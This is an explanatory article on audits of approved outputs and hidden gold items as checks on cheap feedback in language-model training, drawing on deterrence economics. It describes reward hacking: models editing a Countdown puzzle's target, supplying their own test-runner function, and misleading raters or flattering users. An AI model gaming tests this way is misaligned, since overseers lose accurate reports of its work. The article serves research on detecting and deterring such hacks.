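# Sparse ground-truth audits and gold-standard items as checks on cheap feedback

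## Cheap feedback, ground truth and what an audit is

A ground-truth audit is a check on the training of an AI system, which relies on grades that are mostly quick and fallible. In an audit, developers take an output that already has a quick grade and obtain a slower, more expensive judgment that they trust. Audits are *sparse* when developers do this for only a small share of outputs. A related check hides questions with known answers in human graders' work queues to measure how well they grade. Developers use both checks because training a language model takes far more grades than anyone can afford to make accurate.

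### Why the grades are cheap

Once a language model can predict text, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are rated, and the model is updated to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The rating can come from a person, a *reward model* (a second network that imitates people's ratings), a language model acting as judge, or a program that runs tests.

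Every response needs a rating, and even a training run that is tiny by industry standards produces thousands of responses. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles with 32 prompts per step and 8 responses per prompt. Forty such steps produce 10,240 responses. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of one human preference label (a person's choice between two responses) at around a dollar, sometimes above ten, and the price of an AI-generated one at under a cent. At one label per response, labeling the puzzle run would cost between $10,000 and $100,000 with people and about $100 at most with an AI judge.

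A preference label is still a quick opinion. Careful expert judgment costs even more, so developers train on *cheap feedback*, a signal that is available for every output but can be wrong. *Ground truth* here means the expensive judgment that everyone agrees to treat as correct, such as an expert's verdict, a full test suite or a known answer, though experts and test suites can be wrong too.

Sources of cheap feedback err in different ways. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Bias is worse for training because random errors mostly average out over thousands of outputs, while a consistent error can steadily push the model toward the wrong behavior.

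### A hack in two files

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small environment for observing this. The task, taken from the Countdown numbers game, is to combine given numbers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals a target. If the numbers are 3, 7 and 25 and the target is 68, a correct answer is 25 × 3 − 7.

The model receives two Python files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression. The other contains a test that checks whether the expression uses the numbers properly and equals the target. The model returns both files, and the training reward depends on whether the test passes. If the target is 68 and the model can only find 25 + 3 × 7, which equals 46, it can write that expression and change the target to 46. The test then passes even though the original puzzle is unsolved.

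Khalifa and colleagues also computed a true reward, which compares the expression with the original numbers and target, and kept it out of training. One three-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ended up gaming the test on about 60% of problems, and it had changed the target in every such case. They stress that a loophole is enough to cause this, even if the model has no hidden agenda.

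A *hack* is an output that cheap feedback accepts and ground truth rejects. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the same definition. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses automatic checks in place of human ratings. A *weak pass* is any output that cheap feedback accepts, whether correct or a hack, and an ordinary *failure* is an output that it rejects. The scheme has no category for correct answers that cheap feedback rejects, because both Moya and colleagues and Li and colleagues assume that this never happens.

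Average reward doesn't show whether the accepted outputs are correct or hacks. Suppose that 45 of 100 outputs are correct and 5 are hacks, and that after further training 35 are correct and 35 are hacks. Cheap feedback now accepts 70 outputs instead of 50, so average reward has risen even though fewer outputs are correct. The training log would look the same if all 70 were correct.

An *audit* obtains the ground truth for an output that cheap feedback has already graded. The *audit rate*, written $p$, is the share of eligible outputs that auditors check. Usually only weak passes are eligible, since a hack is by definition a weak pass. Three rewards complete the notation:

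| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the Countdown-Code runs of Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | reward for a weak pass | 1.2 |
| $b$ | reward for an ordinary failure | 0.2 |
| $c$ | reward for a hack that an audit has caught | 0.2 or −0.8 |
| $p$ | audit rate | 0.28 |

An unaudited hack keeps the full reward $a$. The designer of an audit scheme chooses $c$ and $p$, and also which outputs to check.

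### From a reward to a push

The *policy* is the model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible output $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. *Policy gradient* methods sample some outputs, score them, and move the parameters along

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

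The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes output $y_i$ more likely. The number $A_i$ is the output's *advantage*, which is its reward minus a baseline. As Lambert explains, a positive advantage moves the parameters to make the output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The size of the advantage scales the update.

Methods differ in where the baseline comes from. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common for training models to reason, samples several outputs for the same prompt and uses the group's mean reward, so that $A_i = r_i - \bar r$. (Many versions also divide by the group's standard deviation, which rescales the pushes.)

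Suppose a group of eight outputs to one Countdown prompt contains one correct answer, one hack and six failures, all well-formed. With $a = 1.2$ and $b = 0.2$, the rewards add up to 3.6 and the mean is 0.45. The correct answer and the hack both pass the weak check, so each has an advantage of 1.2 − 0.45 = +0.75. Each failure has an advantage of 0.2 − 0.45 = −0.25. The update therefore raises the probability of both the correct answer and the hack. It lowers the probability of the failures, even though their rewards are positive, because the advantage depends only on how a reward compares with the rest of the group.

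Now let an audit catch the hack. Its reward drops from $a$ to $c$, the group mean drops with it, and every advantage in the group moves:

| Output | No audit | Hack caught, $c = 0.2$ | Hack caught, $c = -0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +0.75 | +0.875 | +1.0 |
| Hack | +0.75 | −0.125 | −1.0 |
| Each of six failures | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0 |

Setting $c = b = 0.2$ gives the caught hack the same reward as any other failure. The value −0.8 is the *reflected penalty*, $c = 2b - a$, which is as far below the failure reward as the reward for a pass is above it.

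The arithmetic also explains how hacks become common. Training can reinforce only outputs that appear in the sample. Once a hack appears and goes uncaught, the next batch will probably contain more of them. Moya and colleagues derive a version of this loop in which, other things equal, the pressure toward hacks grows with their share of accepted outputs. If a policy never produces a hack, the loop can't start, which fits what Khalifa and colleagues saw. Only two of the eight models they put straight into reinforcement learning learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks, and ran the same reinforcement learning again. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, now hacked on 96% of problems in the final evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, so exploitation of a flawed signal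 is common but not automatic.

### The rater and the policy

In Countdown-Code a program does the cheap grading. When people do it, two different things can go wrong, and they need different checks.

A *rater*, a person paid to judge outputs or label data, may be careless, tired or mistaken about the instructions. A *gold item* is an item with a known answer, placed in the rater's queue to check for these problems. Ideally, it looks like any other item. A rater who approves everything without reading will soon approve a gold item that should be rejected.

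The problem may also lie with the policy, because training can steer it toward outputs that a conscientious rater, working at a reasonable speed, accepts by mistake. Gold items may well miss this. They are prepared in advance, while the policy's outputs keep changing as it is trained on the ratings, so a rater can score perfectly on the gold items and still approve a new hack. To find that hack, someone has to audit the policy's own outputs.

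When an audit contradicts a rating, it shows that the rating was wrong, but not whether the rater was lazy or the output would have fooled anyone. Developers need both audits and gold-standard items to assign blame or decide whom to retrain.

### Can training exploit human approval?

The best-known experiment on this question is now mainly of historical interest and has since had a correction. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguished three rewards: correctness as untimed experts would judge it, the rating a person gives under time pressure, and the automatic proxy for that rating used in training. They trained models on two tasks with known correct answers. One was answering questions about long stories, with two different reward models. The other was programming, where the proxy was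 whether a program passed the two simplest tests.

People then judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five hired readers had three minutes per question, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program. Approval rose by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points in the two story settings and by 14.3 in programming, while correctness barely changed. Among wrong outputs, the share that people approved rose by about 24 points on the stories and 18 on the programs. The researchers had trained the raters, checked their error rates and paid them more for correct verdicts, so if the numbers are sound, the outputs had become harder to judge.

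In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll question the training after going through the original code. The code cut the stories so short that some 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question, and the reward model never saw the story. A policy trained this way can learn to sound right but not to be right. When the critics fixed these faults in one of the two story settings, and also switched to a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared.

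Wen and colleagues defended the restrictions as a realistic picture of raters who cannot check long documents. That fairly describes many raters, but their paper never mentioned the restrictions and presented the setup as standard practice. The critics did not rerun the human study and tested only one of the three settings. They also accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The 2024 result still supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests, which is that training can produce wrong answers that fool attentive people if the reward cannot track correctness. We can infer little about ordinary RLHF from its effect sizes.

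A product provided better evidence that approval misleads in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding such behaviour in check. The clicks came from users, not paid raters, and several things changed at once, so the case doesn't isolate a cause. Before launch, trials with a small group of users had looked good, but some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The testers' reports were in effect a small, informal audit, but OpenAI went with the cheap feedback from users.

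Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, supply a mechanism. Let $g$ equal 1 when a response endorses a user's false belief and 0 when it doesn't, let $r$ be the learned reward, and let $\beta$ measure how hard training pushes toward reward. For gentle pushes,

$$\text{change in average } g \;\approx\; \beta \,\mathrm{Cov}(g, r),$$

with the covariance taken over the responses of the model before this training. Agreement with falsehoods rises if agreeing responses earn more reward, on average, than correcting ones. The size of the shift also depends on how often the starting model already agrees, so a model that almost never does has little for training to amplify. In their experiments such reward gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. They trace the gap back to the preferences of the people who supplied the ratings. Those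 people need not be careless. They may read every word and simply like being agreed with.

### What the checks are for

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what a check is for. Some think the rater is the most likely point of failure and use hidden gold items to keep raters attentive and honest. Advocates of deterrence would audit rarely and set $c$ so low that the expected penalty exceeds whatever a hack gains. A more statistical approach is to treat audits as a sample of the true reward and use them to correct the cheap signal, so that training follows the true reward on average. Others would audit where training most strongly reinforces hidden errors, since each label corrects the most there. And some would not penalize the policy at all, but would use each caught hack to fix the reward that allowed it.

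## Hidden gold items as a check on human raters

Gold items work best against raters who answer without reading. Suppose a queue of two-way choices includes ten items with known answers, and a rater must get at least eight of them right to pass. A rater who clicks at random passes about one time in eighteen. A rater who always clicks the first option fails if that option is right on exactly five of the ten. Gold items can catch either rater without anyone rechecking the rest of their work or comparing it with other raters' work.

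That independence is the main reason to use gold items. A rater's score depends only on the rater and the answer key, so it stays meaningful even if most of the other raters are careless. The score is also available while the work is in progress. Raters who know that the queue contains hidden tests also have a reason to read every item.

### Building and using a gold set

A developer first needs items whose answers nobody would dispute. Experts can label some of these, and others can come from ordinary work. Google's patent *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes software that selects items based on how raters answered them and how accurate those raters are. It keeps updating the set by retiring old items and removing any that prove too subjective.

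Expert labels are slow to produce, and a random batch may contain few examples of the mistakes that matter. In *Programmatic Gold*, Oleson and colleagues (2011) proposed planting those mistakes. People first audit existing labels to learn which errors to plant, and a program then adds those errors to correct items. If raters check summaries against articles, for example, the program can change a year in a correct summary, which a careful rater should then reject. One correct item can yield many gold items this way, and the developer knows exactly which error a rater has missed. A steady supply of new gold items also helps because raters can come to recognize a small set that developers keep reusing.

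The gold items then go into the queue alongside the real ones. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting crowdsourced datasets, includes an example in which people rated tweets for offensiveness in batches of 40 questions. Each batch had five checks. One included the answer the rater should give, two were duplicates to test the rater's consistency, and two were tweets that the researchers had already labeled as inoffensive or highly offensive. The researchers threw out every batch with two or more wrong answers on the checks, which removed 12% of the data.

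Some of that 12% may have been honest work, since a rater who gets each check right 90% of the time will miss at least two out of five in about 8% of batches by chance. Developers can also respond to a low score less drastically, by retraining the rater, withholding a bonus or giving the rater's answers less weight. How severe the response should be depends on how much developers can infer about the rater from the score.

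### What a pass mark reveals

If a rater gets each gold item right with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance of scoring at least eight out of ten is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \binom{10}{k} q^k (1-q)^{10-k}.$$

This is 0.93 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.38 for one who is right 70% of the time. Longer tests with the same 80% pass mark separate the two better:

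| Gold items (pass mark) | Guesser, 50% right | 70% right | 80% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (8) | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| 20 (16) | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 50 (40) | under 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 100 (80) | under 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.56 | over 0.999 |

Ten items are enough to catch raters who are guessing, but too few to judge skill well. Suppose that 80 of 100 raters are right 90% of the time and the other 20 are right 70% of the time. The ten-item test excludes about 18 raters, including 5 or 6 of the better ones, and keeps about 8 of the weaker ones. A rater whose true accuracy is right at the pass mark has about a 50% chance of passing, however long the test is.

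Even with a longer test, a developer can't tell why a rater scores 70%. One rater may read every item and find the work hard. Another may read 40% of the items, get all of those right, and guess on the rest, which also gives 70%. Excluding the first rater punishes honest effort, and retraining the second is probably a waste of time. As a partial remedy, Shah and Zhou suggested in 2016 designing payments around gold items so that raters answer when they are confident and skip when they aren't.

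Reweighting avoids the all-or-nothing decision. Suppose that two raters who are right 60% of the time choose answer A, and one who is right 95% of the time chooses B. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the raters err independently, the probability that B is correct is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.95}{0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.05} \approx 0.89.$$

A majority vote would have picked A. The weaker raters' answers still count for something, so nobody has to discard them.

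### How many gold items are enough?

Every gold item uses paid time that could have gone to an item whose answer nobody knows. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), worked out this trade-off for tasks with numerical answers, such as guessing prices. In their simplest model, rater $j$ answers item $i$ with

$$x_{ij} = \mu_i + b_j + \text{noise},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the true value and $b_j$ is the rater's bias, a tendency to guess high or low. Gold items give an estimate of the bias, and subtracting it corrects the rater's other answers. If each rater answers $\ell$ items and $k$ of them are gold, the average squared error is proportional to

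$$\frac{1 + 1/k}{\ell - k}.$$

More gold items improve the estimate of each rater's bias, which lowers the error, but they leave fewer answers on real items, which raises it. The best number of gold items per rater, $k$, is close to $\sqrt{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the total number of items each rater answers. With 100 items per rater, the best $k$ is 9, and using 1 or 50 instead would raise the error by about two thirds. If raters also differ in how noisy they are, the best $k$ rises to about 15.

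This rule is for correcting answers, and nine or ten gold items are enough to adjust for a rater's habits. The table shows how often a test of that length misjudges a rater, so developers who want to exclude raters or pay them by their scores need more gold items.

### Scoring raters without gold

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) offers a way to estimate, without an answer key, how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records. The method can start from a majority vote on each item. Treating those answers as provisionally true, it calculates how often each observer gives each answer for each true answer. It then re-estimates the probable answer to each item, giving more weight to observers with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

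Combining this idea with gold items can greatly reduce the number of gold items needed. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler estimated biases from all of a rater's answers, not just those on gold items, the best number of gold items fell to about $\ell/\sqrt{n}$, where $\ell$ is the number of answers per rater and $n$ is the number of real items. With 100 answers per rater and 10,000 real items, that is one gold item.

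The saving depends on the statistical model being right. In a simulation where the raters had biases that the model ignored, the combined method needed almost half of the budget to be gold items, and it still did worse than scoring raters on gold alone. In one of the real datasets, 155 students guessed the prices of 80 household items, and all of them tended to guess low. Detecting a shared bias like this requires some known prices, because people who are wrong in the same direction agree with each other.

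Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, likewise conclude that high agreement between raters is neither necessary nor sufficient for good data. This matters for language models because many raters may share a bias toward agreeable answers, which Shapira and colleagues blame for sycophancy. Gold items can expose this bias, but only if whoever writes the answer key doesn't share it.

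### When raters respond to the test

All of these calculations treat a rater's accuracy as fixed, but people decide how hard to work, and they can take the test into account when they do. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyze this choice of effort as a *principal-agent* problem, in which one party pays another whose effort it can't observe.

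In their model, the rater chooses an effort level $\theta$, which could be the share of items the rater reads properly, with random clicks on the rest. The company sees the answers to $n$ gold items and calculates $\hat\theta$, the effort level that would make those answers most likely. It pays every rater a base wage and adds a bonus $W_b$ if $\hat\theta$ reaches a threshold $\tau$.

If a rater's effort is fixed above the threshold, the chance of missing the bonus through bad luck falls exponentially as the number of gold items, $n$, grows. If the chance is 10% with 25 gold items, it is roughly 0.01% with 100.

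A strategic rater won't stay at that level. Someone who is almost certain to get the bonus can read a little less and still be almost certain to get it. The more gold items there are, the more precise the test becomes, and the closer to the threshold the rater can safely go. The rater stops where a further cut in effort would lose as much in expected bonus as it saves in work. If we scale the noise in each gold item to 1 and treat the estimate as normally distributed, this happens where

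$$W_b\sqrt{\frac{n}{2\pi}}\; e^{-n(\theta-\tau)^2/2} = E'(\theta).$$

The left side is the expected bonus the rater loses per unit of effort withdrawn, and $E'(\theta)$ is the rater's cost for that unit of effort. For large $n$, solving for the gap gives $\theta - \tau \approx \sqrt{\log n / n}$. The standard error of the estimate is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the rater is only about $\sqrt{\log n}$ standard errors above the threshold. A normal variable falls at least that far below its mean with probability $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, up to a constant factor.

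In the paper, this rate is $\Theta(1/\sqrt{n\log n})$, where $\Theta$ means that the quantity shrinks exactly this fast, up to constant factors. Going from 25 gold items to 100 now cuts a 10% chance of missing the bonus to about 4%, rather than to 0.01%. Liu, Cai and colleagues also prove that no pass-or-fail bonus that secures the desired effort can guarantee a faster rate.

Gold items can still work when raters are strategic. The company can set the threshold slightly below the effort it wants, and the rater will then choose that effort. However, a rater who does exactly what the company wants will still sometimes miss the bonus, and people who dislike risk will want higher pay to accept that. The company could instead pay in proportion to the average gold score. Its loss then shrinks faster, as $1/n$, but it has less control over which effort level the rater picks.

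### Which items make good gold

The model assumes that a rater's answers to gold items reveal how much effort they put into the rest of their work. Liu, Cai and colleagues derive two criteria from this. Gold items need nearly certain answers, because if thoughtful people split evenly on an item, a wrong answer isn't a sign of carelessness. They also need to look like the other items in the queue, or raters could save their effort for the tests. The researchers suggest using a few tens of gold items, up to about a hundred.

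They use a reward model to find candidate gold items in preference data. If the model gives probability $\hat p$ that people prefer the first response, they score the item's certainty as $2|\hat p - 1/2|$ and take the items with the highest scores. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model matched the recorded preference for over 90% of the items in its most confident tenth. Experts can then remove bad candidates, and probably should, because a reward model learns from people's ratings and can be confidently wrong where those people were wrong.

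The researchers tested the second criterion on 90 raters from Prolific, a site for recruiting study participants. Each rater chose the safer of two responses on nine items, two of which determined a bonus. These two items looked like the others for half of the raters, but for the other half they contained an explicit instruction about which response to select.

| Type of gold item | Accuracy on other items, passed both | Accuracy on other items, missed at least one | Gap |
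|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking items separated good raters from bad ones better than the instructed items did, though the evidence is limited, with only two gold items and 45 people per group. One instructed item was also flawed because it told raters to select a response that recommended posting hurtful comments about an ex, while the task was to choose the safer response. An attentive rater could have failed it in good faith. The experiment mainly measured how well gold items sort raters, not whether they make raters work harder.

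The seven other items had fairly clear answers too. The first criterion is harder to satisfy when the real work is difficult. Larlus, Perronnin and colleagues found this with bird photographs in *Generating Gold Questions for Difficult Visual Recognition Tasks*. Workers had to pick the species from a computer-generated shortlist of five, or answer "none". Random photographs would have made unfair tests because even sincere workers were often wrong, so the researchers built easier gold items, using well-known species as the right answers and very different birds as the alternatives.

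Workers got 78.3% of the gold items right but only 42.5% of the real ones. Those who answered the gold item in a set correctly were right on 43.4% of the real photographs in that set, against 39.4% for those who missed it. Larlus and colleagues read the small difference as a sign that few workers were spotting the gold items and neglecting the rest. That may be so, but the small difference also means that a correct gold answer was very weak evidence of good work on the rest of the set. Some of that weakness is noise, because each set had only one gold item. The rest comes from a trade-off, since an item easy enough to have a fair answer can become a test of attention, with little bearing on skill at the hard cases.

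Another problem with preference data is that ground-truth labels often don't exist, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes in its proposal to collect preferences from ordinary users of language models. Gold items can still check raters on obvious choices, such as a helpful answer against gibberish, but not on close calls. A developer who adds close calls to the gold set will start excluding people for having unusual tastes.

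### Showing raters the answers

Gold items can also help train raters. With *visible gold*, raters learn after submitting an answer that the item was a test and what the right answer was. This gives honest raters who have misunderstood the task a chance to improve before they risk being excluded.

In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues had workers draw boxes around every face in photographs containing 1 to 14 faces. They scored each box's overlap with the true one from 0 to 100 and counted each missed face as 0. The average under ordinary pay was 73.7. It fell to 69.1 when workers were paid more for photographs with more faces, and to 59.5 when a bonus for each correct box replaced most of the pay. Splitting the photographs into smaller jobs didn't help either. Visible gold on about every fifth task was the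 only one of these methods that beat the baseline, raising the score to 75.5.

On long jobs, the quality of workers who saw all of the visible gold at the start declined as they went on, whereas regular tests kept quality steady. The researchers then tried testing often at first and less often later, with an extra test after each failure. They also showed workers their running scores, offered tiered bonuses, and blocked workers who kept failing. The average rose to 79.3, but because they changed all of this together, it's unclear how much of the gain came from learning. Blocking removes weak workers from the data, and many others left after a few tasks once they ran into the checks. In a separate comparison, a bonus for good work and a warning about poor work led to similar quality.

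Once raters have seen the answer to a gold item, it can no longer serve as a hidden test for them, so developers need more gold items. The choice of examples to show can also bias raters toward whatever those examples have in common.

### What developers have published

According to Liu, Cai and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, annotation for language models currently relies on an honor code or on cumbersome expert checks. Two public preference datasets from 2025 give more detail.

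*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes how Meta collected its Community Alignment dataset. Every rater first completed ten training tasks, and a queue of work could move on to real data collection only after its raters had passed at least 85% of the attention tests in it. During collection, raters had to explain 28% of their choices in writing, and reviewers checked these explanations for low effort, copied text and suspected use of AI. Meta mostly responded to problems with extra guidance, but it removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. The dataset was meant to capture how people's preferences differ, so an answer key for the preferences themselves would have defeated its purpose. Attention tests and written explanations let reviewers look for carelessness without treating any preference as the correct one.

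NVIDIA relies more on overlap between raters. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3. They kept the three scores closest to each other and dropped the item if even those differed by more than two points. The remaining 40,476 items have a weighted agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of this agreement comes from the filter, which had already removed the worst disagreements.

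Their data may also show a rating habit that overlap between raters can't reveal. Raters from one vendor tended to give strong preferences, while raters from another, who handled the multilingual items, more often gave hedged ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained people differently, though the multilingual prompts may have been easier. If training is the cause, raters from the same vendor would agree with each other, so the filter wouldn't flag them.

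### Known cases and new ones

Even an ideal gold set only tests raters on cases that somebody already understands. Suppose a rater is right on 95% of gold items and equally accurate on familiar outputs, and the policy then learns a hack that fools everyone. If 10% of its outputs use the hack, the rater's real accuracy is 85.5%. Training on the ratings rewards the hack, so its share may grow. At 40% of outputs, real accuracy is 57%, while the gold score is still 95%.

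Something like this happened to the attentive raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A developer who excluded those with low gold scores would have been fixing the wrong problem.

Gold items become useful again once someone has found the hack. The developer can add examples of it to the gold set, plant variants with the programmatic method, and measure how many raters now catch it. The developer can then use visible gold items to teach the raters who miss it what to look for. But the first example has to come from outside the gold set, usually from an audit of outputs that raters have approved.

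## The case for rare audits with heavy penalties

Auditing outputs that raters have already approved takes expert time, so developers want to do as little of it as they can. Economists who study crime argue that a small chance of a heavy penalty can deter people from breaking the rules, which suggests that a few audits might be enough. In training, a developer could audit one in every hundred approved outputs and give a very low reward to any that turn out to be reward hacks.

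### Becker's trade-off

*law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), a survey for an economics dictionary, traces the argument to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Its modern form comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted in 1974), in which a person commits an offense if its expected utility is higher than that of spending the same time and resources on something else. Offenders can therefore have the same motives as other people and differ only in their costs and benefits.

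Suppose that an offense brings a gain $g$, and that the authorities catch the offender with probability $p$ and impose a fine $f$. If the offender is *risk neutral*, meaning that only the average outcome matters, the offense stops paying when

$$pf \ge g.$$

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Virginia, where a driver who evades a toll must pay the toll plus a fee of up to $100. At the full fee, a driver who dodges a $5 toll owes $105 if caught. Virginia therefore has to catch only one evasion in 21 for evasion to save drivers nothing on average.

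The condition depends on the product of $p$ and $f$, but raising $p$ costs more because it takes police, courts and auditors. A fine only moves money from the offender to everyone else, so Becker puts its social cost at about zero, apart from the cost of collecting it. Halving $p$ and doubling $f$ leaves the expected fine unchanged and saves money on enforcement.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 expense claims, each of which an employee could pad by $50, and checking a claim costs $20. If the company checks half of the claims and fines employees $100 for padding, it spends $10,000 on checks. If it checks 1% and raises the fine to $5,000, it spends $200. The expected fine is $50 in both cases, so risk-neutral employees are equally deterred. The company could save more by checking even fewer claims and raising the fine further. Becker concluded that with risk-neutral offenders, society would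 do best to push $p$ arbitrarily close to zero and raise $f$ to match.

### From fines to rewards

In training, a randomly audited hack earns $a$ when the audit misses it and $c$ when the audit catches it. An honest failure earns $b$. Hacking is no better than failing, on average, when

$$(1-p)\,a + p\,c \le b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\,(a-c) \ge a-b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p \ge \frac{a-b}{a-c}.$$

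The middle inequality is Becker's condition again. The gain from hacking instead of failing is $a-b$, and the fine is $a-c$, the reward lost when a hack is caught.

If a caught hack gets the failure reward, so that $c=b$, the threshold is $p=1$, because a hack risks nothing compared with failing and gains whenever it escapes an audit. The reflected penalty $c=2b-a$ makes the fine twice the gain, so it deters hacking only if auditors check at least half of the weak passes.

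The second environment in Li and colleagues' experiments, built from LeetCode programming problems, has higher stakes. A model can hack it by supplying its own version of the function that runs the tests, which the grader then executes. A weak pass earns 3.5, made up of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, and a well-formed failure earns 0.5. Solving the condition for the penalty gives $c \le a-(a-b)/p$:

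| Audit rate $p$ | Highest $c$ that deters, LeetCode | Highest $c$ that deters, Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| 0.25 | −8.5 | −2.8 |
| 0.1 | −26.5 | −8.8 |
| 0.01 | −296.5 | −98.8 |

Li and colleagues used the reflected penalty with audit rates of 0.33 in LeetCode and 0.28 in Countdown-Code. If auditors picked weak passes at random at those rates, a hack would still receive an average reward of about 1.5 in LeetCode, where a failure receives 0.5, and 0.64 in Countdown-Code, where a failure receives 0.2. By Becker's logic, a policy that can't solve a problem should keep hacking it. To deter hacking at those rates, the penalties would have to be about −5.6 in LeetCode and −2.4 in Countdown-Code.

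A correct answer earns $a$ whether or not anyone audits it, while a hack averages less than $a$ whenever $p>0$ and $c<a$. Even very rare audits therefore favor solving a problem that the policy can reliably solve, although the margin may be tiny. At $p=0.01$ with the reflected penalty, a correct answer in LeetCode averages 0.06 more than a hack. The threshold therefore matters most on problems that the policy can't yet solve.

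Many problems fall in between. Suppose that an honest attempt succeeds with probability $s$ and that a hack always passes the weak check. The honest attempt then averages $sa+(1-s)b$, and the threshold becomes

$$p \ge (1-s)\,\frac{a-b}{a-c}.$$

With the reflected penalty, the required audit rate is $(1-s)/2$. Auditing 10% of weak passes is enough for problems that the policy solves 80% of the time, but problems that it solves 20% of the time need 40%. A single audit rate can therefore remove the incentive to hack easy problems but leave it in place on hard ones.

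### Limits on the penalty

Few economists recommend combining very low audit rates with ruinous fines, and Polinsky and Shavell list several reasons why. The most basic is that offenders may be unable to pay. An employee who has only $1,000 loses $1,000 whether the fine is $1,000 or $5,000, so deterring a $50 fraud requires a catch rate of at least 5%. Prison can add to the punishment, but unlike a fine it is expensive for society.

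A developer can in principle set a policy's reward as low as they like, whereas a person's fine is limited by what they can pay. But some training methods limit the effect of a very low reward. Li and colleagues prove that if training divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, no output in a group of 16 can have an advantage below −3.75. A single caught hack in such a group therefore has almost the same effect on training at a reward of −26.5 as at −2,650.

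Maximal fines also weaken *marginal deterrence*, the incentive to choose the less harmful of two offenses. If kidnapping carries the maximum sentence, a kidnapper faces no added penalty for killing the victim. Penalties that rise with the harm restore that incentive, but they may have to start so low that they no longer deter minor offenses. The reward scheme above applies the same penalty, $c$, to every caught hack, so a program that fails one obscure test receives the same reward as one that replaces the whole test suite.

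Mistakes weaken deterrence as well. Let $\varepsilon_A$ be the chance that the authorities clear a guilty person whom they have investigated, and $\varepsilon_C$ the chance that they punish an innocent one. If they are equally likely to investigate either, the condition becomes

$$p\,(1-\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_C)\,f \ge g.$$

Clearing 10% of the guilty and punishing 10% of the innocent would remove a fifth of the deterrent. Wrongful punishment weakens deterrence because it makes obeying the law less safe, so people have less to gain by obeying it. It also discourages lawful activities that might attract an accusation.

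Because the audits cover only weak passes, the only answers they can wrongly punish are correct ones. With $c=-26.5$ in LeetCode, one false accusation takes 30 points from a correct answer, ten times its usual lead over a failure. Raising the penalty $f$ can also lower $p$ if, as Becker suggests may happen, judges and juries refuse to convict when punishments are very high.

The trade-off also depends on attitudes to risk. Most people would rather face an even chance of a $100 fine than a 1% chance of a $5,000 one, although both average $50. Rare heavy fines therefore deter risk-averse people even better than the simple condition implies, which Becker took as a further argument for such fines. Polinsky and Shavell also count the burden of bearing the risk, and conclude that the best fine may be well below the maximum. For people who enjoy risk, raising $p$ deters more than raising $f$ by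 the same percentage. Becker thought that most offenders were risk-seeking, because the crime data of the time suggested that they responded more to certainty than to severity.

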